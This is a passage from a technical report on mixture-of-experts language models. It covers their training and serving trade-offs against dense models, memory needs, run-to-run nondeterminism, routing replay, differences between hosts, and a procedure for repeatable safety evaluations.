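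MoE models that need similar compute per token can differ greatly in size. Wan, Han and colleagues trained more than 670 MoE models for *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), and accounted for arithmetic per token, active parameters and total parameters separately. Three of their designs needed almost the same arithmetic per token but stored between 5.3 and 10 billion parameters. They also found that the range of near-optimal designs widens as compute grows. Developers of very large models can therefore depart from the recommended design to suit their hardware with little loss in performance, which may be one reason the number and size of experts still vary so much between models.

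The advantage can disappear at the smallest scales. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoE models with 10 and 20 million active parameters did worse than dense ones when trained on the amount of text usually considered optimal for a dense model. The 10-million-parameter models did better than dense ones when both were trained on 20 times as much text, and the 20-million-parameter models did so with five times as much. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that leverage grows with compute.

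Whether an MoE model beats a dense one also depends on which quantity the researcher holds equal. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a small MoE model took about 10,000 training steps to overtake a dense model with equal computation per token. A dense model with the same total of 85 million parameters beat every MoE variant, but its feed-forward blocks did 93 times as much computation per token. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that an MoE model can beat a dense model with the same total parameters if both use the same total training compute. The MoE model uses less compute per token, so it trains on many more tokens, and reusing some of its training text keeps the amount of unique data equal too.

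### A worked comparison

A developer with 10²² FLOPs and 333 billion tokens of text can train either a dense model with 5 billion parameters or an MoE model with 100 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active. The MoE model runs eight of its 256 experts in each layer. If its leverage is seven, meaning that a dense model would need seven times the compute to perform as well, it should match a dense model with 35 billion parameters trained on the same text.

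| | Dense, 5 billion | MoE, 5 of 100 billion active | Dense, 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²² FLOPs | 10²² FLOPs | 7 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Memory for parameters, at one byte each | 5 GB | 100 GB | 35 GB |
| Arithmetic per generated token | 10 billion FLOPs | 10 billion FLOPs | 70 billion FLOPs |

For training, the MoE model is the clear choice. It gives the quality of the 35-billion-parameter model at a seventh of the compute.

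Serving, which means running the finished model for users, is less simple. At each step, the chip generates one token for each conversation in the batch, and it has to read the parameters it needs from memory. It reads each of these parameters once per step, however many tokens use it. With few conversations, reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from memory, limits the speed.

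The next table assumes a chip like the one that Adhinarayanan and Jayasena model in *The qs Inequality* (2026). The chip reads 8 terabytes a second from memory and performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Each figure is the upper limit on tokens generated per second for the whole batch, assuming tokens are spread evenly over the experts.

| Conversations in the batch | Dense, 5 billion | MoE, 5 of 100 billion active | Dense, 35 billion |
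|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 230 |
| 32 | 51,000 | 4,000 | 7,300 |
| 256 | 410,000 | 20,000 | 59,000 |
| 4,096 | 450,000 | 330,000 | 64,000 |

When the chip handles one conversation, it reads only 5 GB per step for the MoE model and 35 GB for a dense model of equal quality, so the MoE model is seven times as fast. With 32 conversations at once, different tokens need different experts, so the chip reads about 65 GB per step for the MoE model but still 35 GB for the dense one. The MoE model becomes slower than the dense model at about 13 conversations and faster again at about 800, when the chip's arithmetic speed limits the dense model.

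The example leaves out attention, traffic between chips and the memory that each conversation needs. It still shows why a person running a model alone (if they have enough memory for it) and an operator with thousands of users benefit from the saving in arithmetic, while a company with a few dozen users may not.

### Why serving needs large batches

The average number of tokens per expert is the batch size times the number of experts each token uses, divided by the number of experts in the layer. *FORGE* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses eight of 256 experts for each token, so a batch of 32 tokens averages one token per expert. The chip then loads a whole expert to process one token.

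Measurements show the same effect. In *SlimWise* (2026), the chip read about 75 per cent of a 60-gigabyte pool of experts at each step with a batch of 64. Even at the largest batch tested with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each expert processed fewer than ten tokens on average. The problem has grown as developers have moved to larger numbers of smaller experts. According to *Sieve* (2026), memory bandwidth limits almost none of Mixtral's experts at batches of 64 or more, but still limits a substantial share of the experts in newer models.

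These limits apply to generating text. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so the experts do much more computation each time their parameters are loaded from memory.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, who work at the chip company AMD, offer a way to test the argument by comparing an MoE model with a dense model of equal quality. They use s for the share of experts that run for each token, and q for how many times larger the dense model must be than the MoE model's active part to match its quality. Once a batch is large enough to use nearly every expert, the MoE model reads 1/(qs) times as many bytes of feed-forward parameters per token as the dense model. DeepSeek-V3 has s = 1/32, and they assume q = 5, so it reads 6.4 times as many. In a simulation of 64 chips, the dense model generates 2.1 times as many tokens per second as the MoE model when conversations are 1,000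 tokens long, and 5.3 times as many when they are 16,000. The MoE model loses time mainly on traffic between chips in short conversations, and on reading parameters in long ones.

These results come from a model of the hardware, and the dense competitor is hypothetical. The calculation also makes that competitor rather small, at about 105 billion parameters, because it takes 1/32 of V3's total parameters as the active part and multiplies by five. But V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, because attention and the shared expert always run, and five times that is 185 billion. A competitor of that size would have a smaller advantage. DeepSeek's compressed form of attention also offers a practical way to raise the batch size. It needs less memory access for each conversation, which, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025), allows batches large enough to bring the experts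 much closer to full use of the chip.

Operators get the large batches by serving thousands of people at once and spreading the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds only a few experts and receives tokens for them from all users. Yuan and Long (2026) estimate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips can serve DeepSeek-R1 to about 16 people at a comfortable speed, for about $21 per million tokens. By their estimate, a cluster of 96 such chips costs $0.26 per million, about 80 times less, but only if it has enough users to keep it busy.

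A measurement supports the cluster figure. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-chip machine in a 96-chip cluster, the same rate that Yuan and Long use. The single-machine figure is less certain, because Yuan and Long are arguing for a particular memory-heavy chip, and the same machine costs $9.41 per million tokens if it serves 100 people slowly.

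Smaller installations have also improved. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 4,670 tokens per second per machine for a system spread over 16 Nvidia H20 chips, and 271 for a single machine serving one conversation. Yuan and Long's eight-chip machine generates about 270 for its 16 users combined. The models and chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but a small installation need not be as wasteful as their estimate suggests.

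### Why the best design on paper is not the best on a cluster

Developers pay for training chips by the hour, and some of that time is spent sending tokens to experts on other chips, starting many small calculations, or waiting for the slowest processor. If a sparser model loses more time this way, its advantage per dollar is smaller than its advantage per FLOP.

Sarkar and colleagues put this into the choice of architecture. They combine their scaling law with a model of how fast a given design runs on a given cluster, using timings they measured on Nvidia B200 chips. On 512 chips, the sparsest design they compared needs 1.70 times as much machine time per FLOP as the least sparse. Going from the coarsest experts to the finest raises the time per FLOP by a factor of 2.66. If a sevenfold saving in arithmetic met the first of these penalties in full, it would shrink to about fourfold. (That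 is only a rough guide, because their baseline is an MoE model and not a dense one.)

When the budget is measured in chip-days, making a model sparser helps only up to a point. The best designs activate between 3.7 and 8.5 per cent of their parameters for each token. Nine of the 13 major releases in the previous section's table fall within this range.

Sarkar and colleagues searched for the best model that 256 chips could train in 20 days. The best design has 14.5 billion active parameters, 4.4 per cent of its total, and the cluster does 1.23 × 10²³ FLOPs of useful work when training it. A less sparse design raises that figure to 1.94 × 10²³ but has a higher predicted loss. The best choice is therefore neither the sparsest design nor the one that uses the hardware most fully.

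They also trained four of the designs, the largest with 250 billion total parameters, and the measured speeds matched the predicted order. For much of training, a design with very small experts had the lowest loss for a given number of FLOPs. But a design with larger experts had the lowest loss for a given amount of machine time, because it got about 1.2 times as much computation from the same hardware. The gap was close to the noise in the curves, and four runs are too few to confirm the best activation ratio. The 1.70 and 2.66 figures also depend on their software and on their use of eight-chip machines. Faster links between chips would reduce the penalty.

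Sparse training is also harder to keep stable. Sarkar and colleagues started from the bias-based load balancing that DeepSeek uses and had to add several modifications, including a fixed length for the router's vectors and controlled random noise in expert selection.

MoE models remain harder to train during the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, compares a dense 14-billion-parameter model with an MoE model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. The MoE model needs less computation and can ultimately learn more, but it takes more memory and trains less stably. It also breaks GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. GRPO compares each token's probability before and after a model update, and an update that sends the token to different experts can distort the comparison.

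### Repeated data

MoE models need more text than dense models to make the best use of a training budget. For a budget of 10²² FLOPs, the formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted for the best split between model size and data give about 180 billion tokens for a dense model and about 320 billion for an MoE model. A developer without enough new text has to repeat text during training, which works less well for MoE models than for dense ones.

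In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and MoE models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. They fixed the total number of training tokens for each size and varied how much of the text was unique. At four repetitions, a model trained four times on a quarter as much unique text. Eight repetitions did little harm to dense models with 80 million parameters, but repetition began to harm MoE models with the same number of active parameters at four. The MoE models still performed better than the dense models at 16 repetitions, but much worse at 32.

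The effect of repetition was similar for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopaedia articles. It varied with a model's total parameters rather than its active ones. A dense model with 200 million parameters responded roughly like MoE models with 80 million active parameters and 158 or 244 million in total.

Jha and colleagues' explanation is that the router's choices settle early in training, so each expert keeps seeing the same small part of the data and memorises it. Their evidence is a correlation between expert specialisation and overfitting, which does not establish the cause. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped a great deal. With enough of it, MoE models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions of the data, although no remedy did as well as training on unique text.

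Theorists disagree about which parameter count should matter. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an error bound that grows with active parameters, plus a term for the number of possible routes. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, derive a bound that grows with the parameters of all the experts, and prove that for simple linear experts no method can avoid this dependence in the worst case. Each token uses only a few experts, but a varied dataset uses all of them, and each must learn from its own share of the examples. Both results concern idealised models, but the experiments on repetition fit the second better.

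For most developers, the practical risk from repeating training data is moderate. They seldom repeat their whole dataset 32 times, though they do repeat scarce material, such as encyclopaedia text, more often than web pages. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated academic papers with fresh web text, the harm was much smaller. They found no such reduction for repeated code mixed with the same web text.

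### When a dense model is the better choice

Memory is the most common reason to prefer a dense model. If a phone or laptop can hold only 4 billion parameters, a dense model that uses all of them for each token will usually perform better than an MoE model that uses a few hundred million. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger MoE model, takes about 400 GB even at four bits per parameter, and Yuan and Long estimate that the smallest suitable GPU machine costs about $350,000.

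A dense model also suits a company that expects tens or hundreds of simultaneous users on its own machines, the range in which it did better in the worked example. The company must be willing to pay more for training or use a model that someone else has paid to train. Very small training budgets, heavily repeated data and a team's reliance on standard reinforcement-learning tools are also reasons to choose a dense model.

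Adhinarayanan and Jayasena suggest combining the two designs by training an MoE model and then distilling it, or training a smaller dense model to imitate it. They do not test the idea, but some developers already do something similar. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes leading Chinese companies using MoE models of 100 to 700 billion parameters as teachers for many smaller models.

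### Why open releases in particular

The saving in training compute is the best-supported reason the design has spread, and it applies to developers whether or not they publish their weights. Some other explanations apply more directly to open releases.

DeepSeek published its designs and parts of its software, and other developers have reused them. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon state that they follow DeepSeek-V3 in giving every MoE layer one shared expert, and their load balancing builds on DeepSeek's method. Z.ai's GLM-5 and Amazon's Ergo both select eight of 256 experts, as V3 does. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, have integrated DeepEP, DeepSeek's code for moving tokens between chips.

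This shared software has removed much of the work of running a new MoE model. In May 2025, LMSYS nearly matched the speed DeepSeek had reported for its own system, and LMSYS believed its implementation was the first open-source one to do so at large scale. By 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, both supported DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Nvidia chips as soon as it was released. The reuse is well documented, but it is less clear whether developers would have chosen dense models without it, since MoE models would still have saved compute.

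Limited chip supply in China is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Hugging Face calls MoE a "natural solution" under China's constraints but does not test the claim. It also says that MoE models run more experts for harder tasks, although the models described here use fixed top-k routing, which does not do this. A chip shortage makes any saving in compute more valuable, and most of the large open models come from China. However, Mistral AI in France released Mixtral before DeepSeek's models became prominent, and Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have since chosen MoE without facing the same restrictions. Chip limits may have strengthened the preference for MoE in China, but they cannot explain its adoption everywhere.

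Nvidia's H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market under American export rules, has far less arithmetic capacity than the newer B300. Yet when LMSYS served V4-Pro to a single user, a machine with H20 chips reached 271 tokens per second, against a reported 383.7 on B300s. Memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic in that setting, so a chip with restricted computing power loses less speed than its specifications suggest. This shows that such chips can serve large MoE models well, but it is only slight, indirect evidence that developers chose the architecture for that reason.

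Cheap hosting is better supported as an effect of MoE architectures than as a reason developers choose them. The cluster measurements show that a busy host can offer a large MoE model at a low price, and open weights allow many hosts to compete for the same users. That helps explain why people use these models through hosting services. But no developer's account cited here shows that the developer chose the architecture to suit hosts. The economics are also less favourable for small organisations that download the weights and run the models themselves.

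## Running the model and getting repeatable results

An examiner who wants to test an open-weight model without relying on its developer needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, including the inactive ones. Even then, the same prompt can produce different text on different machines, or on the same machine at different times.

### How much memory an examiner needs

Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they would take up 5.56 terabytes, enough to fill 70 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Moonshot AI distributes a much smaller version that uses quantisation, which means storing parameters with fewer bits. This slightly changes the model. According to Moonshot AI's technical report for K3, the routed experts use a four-bit format called MXFP4, while attention, the shared experts and the routers stay in higher precision. In MXFP4, each group of 32 numbers shares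 an eight-bit scale, so each parameter takes up an average of 4.25 bits.

| Part of Kimi K3 | Parameters | At 16 bits | As released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2.72 trillion | 5.45 TB | 1.45 TB |
| Everything else | 0.06 trillion | 0.11 TB | 0.11 TB |
| Total | 2.78 trillion | 5.56 TB | 1.56 TB |

The total matches the size of the download, about 1.56 TB. An examiner gains nothing by expanding the file to 16 bits, because Moonshot applied the four-bit rounding throughout post-training and so tuned the four-bit model itself.

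A machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1.13 TB of memory, which is too little for Kimi K3. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported running the model on two such machines. The weights filled 103 GB of each chip's 141 GB, and the model took 13 minutes to start. It generated 17 tokens per second for one conversation and a combined 147 for 54 simultaneous conversations. The same user had first tried vLLM, but a loading fault put 130 GB of weights on each chip, which left too little room for conversations. vLLM's guide to K3 lists a minimum of eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, the set-up on which Nvidia tested the model. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production, but an examiner with no customers to serve can manage with far fewer.

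Smaller models fit on much less hardware. Meta runs its 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. The model would take 1.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter, so the desktop version must use no more than about ten. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 60 GB at 16 bits and fits on a single 80 GB chip. Much of the research on repeatability uses that model or smaller ones, so the figures it reports may not hold exactly for a model the size of K3.

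### Own machines, rented machines or a provider

An examiner can buy machines, rent them by the hour, or send prompts to a company that already hosts the model, and this choice determines what the examiner can check.

| | Own machines | Rented machines | Provider's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and their precision | Examiner checks the files | Examiner checks the files | Examiner relies on the provider's description |
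| Serving software and batch size | Examiner sets them | Examiner sets them | Usually hidden |
| Hardware | Stays the same | May differ between rentals | May change during a test |
| Experts chosen for each token | Examiner can log them | Examiner can log them | Usually hidden |
| Test questions | Stay private | Pass through a rented machine | Go to the provider |

A provider is usually the cheapest option for a modest test. SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's price for K3 as $15 per million output tokens. A test with 1,000 questions and 10,000 tokens per answer produces 10 million tokens, which costs $150. At the 147 tokens per second that the Hugging Face user measured, the same test would occupy 16 rented chips for 19 hours, or about 300 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that costs $900. The user's system was still speeding up as conversations were added, so better tuning would narrow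 the cost gap.

A provider's service is enough for a first look at what a model can do. An examiner needs the weights to see which experts ran, switch some of them off, or rule out a fault in the hosting.

### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

The serving software normally draws each new token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

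Models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test with Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

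The differences arise in five steps:

1. The chip rounds every sum. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 + 4 stays at 1,230 if the chip adds from left to right, because each 4 is too small to register. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps fewer than three significant digits.
2. The batch size changes the order of addition. To keep the whole chip busy, the software divides a long sum among the chip's cores in one way for a single request and in another way for a hundred.
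3. Other people's requests determine the batch size. On a shared server, it rises and falls with the number of users.
4. The rounding differences reach the router. If two experts have almost the same score, a tiny change can swap them.
5. The changes reach the final probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied there, a different one wins, and all the later text builds on it.

The second step comes mainly from unpredictable variation in which other requests arrive at the same time. Engineers often blame parallel cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines showed that this is not the main cause. The same matrix multiplication on the same batch gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same answers.

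Fixing the number of requests in a batch is not enough to make an MoE model's results repeatable, because the texts in the batch determine how many tokens go to each expert, and so the size of the matrix that each expert multiplies. *Beyond Routing* (2026) reports that this regrouping can create small but consequential differences when researchers test several alternatives in one batch. The study therefore ran each calculation with a batch size of one and rejected any run that did not reproduce the baseline exactly.

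### How a near-tie flips an expert

In the earlier example with four experts, expert 3 replaced expert 2 once expert 3's score passed 1.0, and it then received 27 per cent of the weight in the layer's output. If expert 3 scores 0.999, rounding alone can cause this swap.

Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, measured how often such near-ties occur in small models trained from scratch. Xin counted a decision as a near-tie if the gap between the scores of the last expert chosen and the first one rejected was less than 1 per cent of the spread of that token's scores. Near-ties made up 2.7 per cent of decisions with 8 experts per layer, and 23 per cent with 64 smaller experts and the same total and active size. Early in training, the decisions that differed between two otherwise identical runs were almost exactly the near-ties.

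The largest open models have hundreds of experts per layer, so near-ties are probably common in them too. But in Xin's experiments, the final outputs drifted apart by about the same amount regardless of the number of experts, probably because each expert contributes less to the result when there are many small ones.

### When other users' text decides which experts run

Capacity limits on experts create a different problem, because other tokens in the batch can affect how the model processes the examiner's token. Suppose each expert has two places in a batch, and the router sends the examiner's token to expert 1. If two other tokens have already filled those places, the examiner's token skips the layer.

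Here the result depends on other users' text even with exact arithmetic, so neither higher precision nor a fixed order of addition helps. The examiner has to remove the limit or run each prompt alone.

This is probably uncommon in current open models. Li reports that large MoE models now generally use "dropless" software, which processes every token no matter how uneven the load is. But a provider's customers cannot confirm this from outside. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examines commercial models that judge other models' answers and finds that their verdicts change between runs at temperature zero, even with the model version fixed. It lists three plausible causes, which are routing that depends on other users' requests, batch-dependent rounding, and hardware changes, but its tests could not separate them.

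### What dense models share

Most of this variation also affects dense models. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four dense models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. With BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. With 32-bit arithmetic, these figures fell to zero and 0.12. The model writes long chains of reasoning, so a small numerical difference has many opportunities to change a token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives shorter answers, had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points on AIME'24.

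Software settings can change even more of the text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) switched the program that computes attention in the dense model Qwen3-8B, which changed the text of its answers to 55 per cent of 256 mathematics questions. Repeated runs with the same program differed on less than 1 per cent. In another test, prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when two prompts begin in the same way, changed 51.5 per cent of answers. The final answer is often still correct when the wording changes. Accuracy was 90.2 per cent with one attention program and 92.6 per cent with the other, a gap too small to rank them on a single test.

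Direct evidence that MoE models are more sensitive to batch size than dense models is weak. Verma ran one prompt in five different batches and at first found four distinct answers from an MoE model and two from a dense one. In repeated tests, the MoE model gave two distinct answers and the dense model gave one, but a larger dense model also gave two. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, another MoE model, averaged 3.8 distinct answers. The models differ in size and software as well as architecture, and Verma did not record which experts ran.

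| Cause of different outputs | Dense models | MoE models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of addition changes with batch size | Yes | Yes | Software that always adds in the same order |
| Different attention program or cache setting | Yes | Yes | Same program and settings |
| Other texts change the number of tokens per expert | No | Yes | Same-order software, or one prompt at a time |
| Nearly tied experts swap places | No | Yes | Same-order software, or replay of recorded choices |
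| A full expert turns a token away | No | Yes | No capacity limit, or one prompt at a time |

Thinking Machines wrote software that does the arithmetic in the same order every time, and with it all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The software is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a separate test on Qwen3-8B. It also does not guarantee that two different types of chip will give the same answer.

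*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a more thorough remedy, which is to compute with whole numbers. These give the same sum in any order, so the choice of experts depends only on the weights and the input, not on the machine. The paper reports running Qwen3-30B-A3B this way. But an examiner who uses the method would be testing a different calculation from the one that ordinary users run.

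### Routing replay

The clearest measurements of routing differences come from reinforcement learning. Developers usually generate a model's answers with one program and update its parameters with another, and the two can route the same text to different experts.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in the serving program SGLang, then ran the same text through the training program Megatron. The two programs chose different experts in about 10 per cent of routing decisions. They chose a different expert in at least one layer for 94 per cent of tokens, and in about six of the model's 48 layers for the average token.

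They also compared the probabilities that the two programs gave each token, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B.

Their remedy, routing replay, records the experts that ran during generation and makes the training program use the same ones. The training program still calculates the weights by applying a softmax to its own scores, but only for the recorded experts. In the near-tie example, replay would run experts 1 and 2 even if the training program scored expert 3 slightly above expert 2, because experts 1 and 2 ran during generation.

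With replay, the divergence fell to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level. This is better evidence that expert choice adds to the variation than Verma's comparison is, because the model stays the same and only the routing changes. The remaining divergence comes from rounding, which replay does not affect.

Without replay, reinforcement learning with the standard GRPO method collapsed after 60 steps in one experiment, and its best average score on four mathematics tests was 62.2. With replay, it reached 71.8 and was still stable when the experiment ended at 180 steps. Replay added 3.45 per cent to the time per token. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that runs one expert per token, calls replay the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. A different training method, GSPO, also avoided collapse in one of Ma and colleagues' experiments.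 *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that replay biases the gradient when it forces the model to use experts that its current router would not choose.

An examiner can also use the same records in interpretability work, which often involves passing saved text through research software that differs from the serving program. Replaying the records ensures that the experts under study are the ones that produced the text.

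*Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a post-training system, reports that SGLang can return the chosen experts along with each answer. The record contains one 32-bit number for each expert chosen in each layer for each token. For K3, with 92 MoE layers and 16 routed experts per token, that is 5.9 kilobytes per token, or 59 GB for a test that produces 10 million tokens, which is easy to store alongside the 1.56 TB model.

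### Different hosts of the same weights

Companies that offer the same open-weight model do not always deliver the same quality. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how users of its K2 Thinking model reported odd benchmark scores. The company traced many of them to wrong settings, such as the temperature. It then found a large gap on one benchmark between its own service and another company's, and concluded after further testing that such gaps were widespread.

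Moonshot responded by publishing the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which compares a host with the official service on six checks:

- whether the host enforces the required settings;
- a five-minute test of reading text in images;
- a broader test of image processing;
- AIME2025, whose long answers can expose faulty caching and damage from quantisation;
- whether the model calls outside tools when it should and in the right format;
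- SWE-Bench, a programming test, which Moonshot has not published as part of the package.

A full run took about 15 hours on two machines with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the settings check sends forbidden values that a correct host should reject. These include any temperature other than the default, so an examiner using a compliant host of these models cannot set the temperature to zero and has to rely on repeated runs.

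Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* promotes the official service as much better at tool calls, but Moonshot sells access to its own models and has an interest in the result. Its account of the verifier gives no scores for other hosts, so it does not show how large the gaps are.

Other evidence makes its claim plausible. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) examines how the choice of serving program affects results. According to Verma, the paper held the weights, prompts, precision and hardware fixed and found that one reasoning model's score on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 points across five programs. The success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points. Some of the variation came from default settings that a user can correct, and some from rounding differences caused by speed optimisations.

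Tool calls are especially easy to break because a small formatting error can make a correct request unusable. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an effort to make Kimi K2 perform as well on vLLM as on Moonshot's service, which had completed thousands of tool calls without a formatting error. The test program can also cause faults. According to the Kimi K3 model card, each new request in a conversation must include the model's earlier reasoning as well as its visible answers. A test that omits the reasoning runs the model under conditions Moonshot did not train it for.

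### Quantised copies

Hosts can also run the same model at different precisions. In August, Nvidia (2026) released its own version of K3 in another four-bit format, NVFP4, which it offers to companies that host models. A customer who asks for "Kimi K3" might therefore get either version.

Two hosts with identical weight files can run different calculations. Moonshot designed K3 to use eight-bit numbers for activations, the values that pass between the model's parts. The Hugging Face user's H200 chips do not directly support K3's four-bit weight format, so the software expanded the weights and used 16-bit activations. For AMD chips, vLLM's guide describes a setting that switches activations between eight and 16 bits.

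These changes can alter routing even when the router stays at full precision, because a router's input includes the output of quantised experts in earlier layers. A result from one copy is therefore only indirect evidence about another, and a more heavily altered copy may need new safety tests.

### How run-to-run variation widens the error

Suppose an examiner gives the 500 problems in MATH500 to a host and to a trusted reference system. The reference scores 90 per cent and the host 88. If the model were perfectly repeatable, this gap would prove that the two systems differ, since both answered the same questions.

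Yuan and colleagues' standard deviation of 1.04 points gives a more realistic margin. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 1.04 × √2, or 1.47 points. About 95 per cent of chance differences fall within 1.96 times that, or 2.9 points either way, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. Averaging five runs on each system reduces the margin by a factor of √5, to 1.3 points, and a two-point gap would then be good evidence of a real difference.

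| Test | Standard deviation between runs | Margin with one run each | Margin with five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 points | ±2.9 points | ±1.3 points |
| AIME'24 (30 problems) | 9.15 points | ±25 points | ±11 points |

The five runs must be able to differ. Repeating the same batch on the same machine at temperature zero may produce the same answers five times, so the examiner should vary the other prompts in the batch, or use the developer's recommended temperature with a new random seed for each run.

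These margins apply to a fixed set of questions. To estimate the score on new questions of the same kind, the examiner also has to allow for chance in which questions the test includes. For a score of 90 per cent on 500 questions, the usual formula gives a margin of ±2.6 points. This margin already includes the chance variation in each answer, so adding the run-to-run margin would count that variation twice.

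Examiners need many more attempts to get repeatable results when successes are rare. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) reports a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3 to 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, another examiner who also makes ten attempts has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no success.

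### A procedure for repeatable tests

1. **Fix the weights.** Download them, and record the exact version and a checksum, a short code that changes if the files do.
2. **Fix the precision and hardware.** Record the number of bits for both weights and activations, along with the type and number of chips.
3. **Fix the software.** Record the serving program and its version, the attention program, and how it spreads experts over chips. Turn prefix caching off and check that experts have no capacity limit.
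4. **Allow long enough answers.** When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to eight tokens per answer, it scored 0.08 per cent on a mathematics test. With 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18 per cent. Report how many answers reached the limit.
5. **Check repeatability.** At temperature zero, run a few dozen prompts twice, one at a time, and then again in batches with unrelated text. If the first two runs differ, the fault lies in the software or hardware. If only the batched run differs, the batch is the cause.
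6. **Make close comparisons without restarting the program.** *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026), a study of quantised MoE models, found that results repeated exactly within one process but varied slightly between processes.
7. **Log the routing.** Save the chosen experts with the text of each answer. The log also shows which experts the test reached.
8. **Repeat the whole test.** *Pinned and Still Unstable* treats five runs as a practical minimum for AI judges when ten would cost too much, and the same number is a reasonable start here. If an AI judge marks the answers, repeat its marking too.
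9. **Report the spread.** Publish the score of every run as well as the average and standard deviation. If others will compare the result with their own, add runs on a second type of machine.
10. **Check a provider before and after.** If the test uses a provider, run the developer's verifier first, where one exists. Record the provider and the dates, and repeat some of the first prompts at the end to see whether the service has changed.

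## Checking how much of the model a test exercises

A safety test can use far more of Kimi K3 than the 3.7 per cent of parameters used for each token, because different tokens use different experts. K3's routers pick 16 of 896 experts in each layer, so if the load is even, each expert runs on 1.8 per cent of tokens. The chance that a particular expert is never used in a 500-token page is then about 0.01 per cent.

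Real routing is much less even than this, and an expert that runs once has hardly been examined. An examiner who logs the routing can measure coverage in three ways:

| Measure | What the examiner counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts ever used | Experts that ran at least once | Soon gets close to 100 per cent |
| Frequency of use | Tokens that each expert processed | A poor guide to which experts matter |
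| Combinations | Sets of experts that ran together | Far too many to cover |

### How many experts ordinary tests reach

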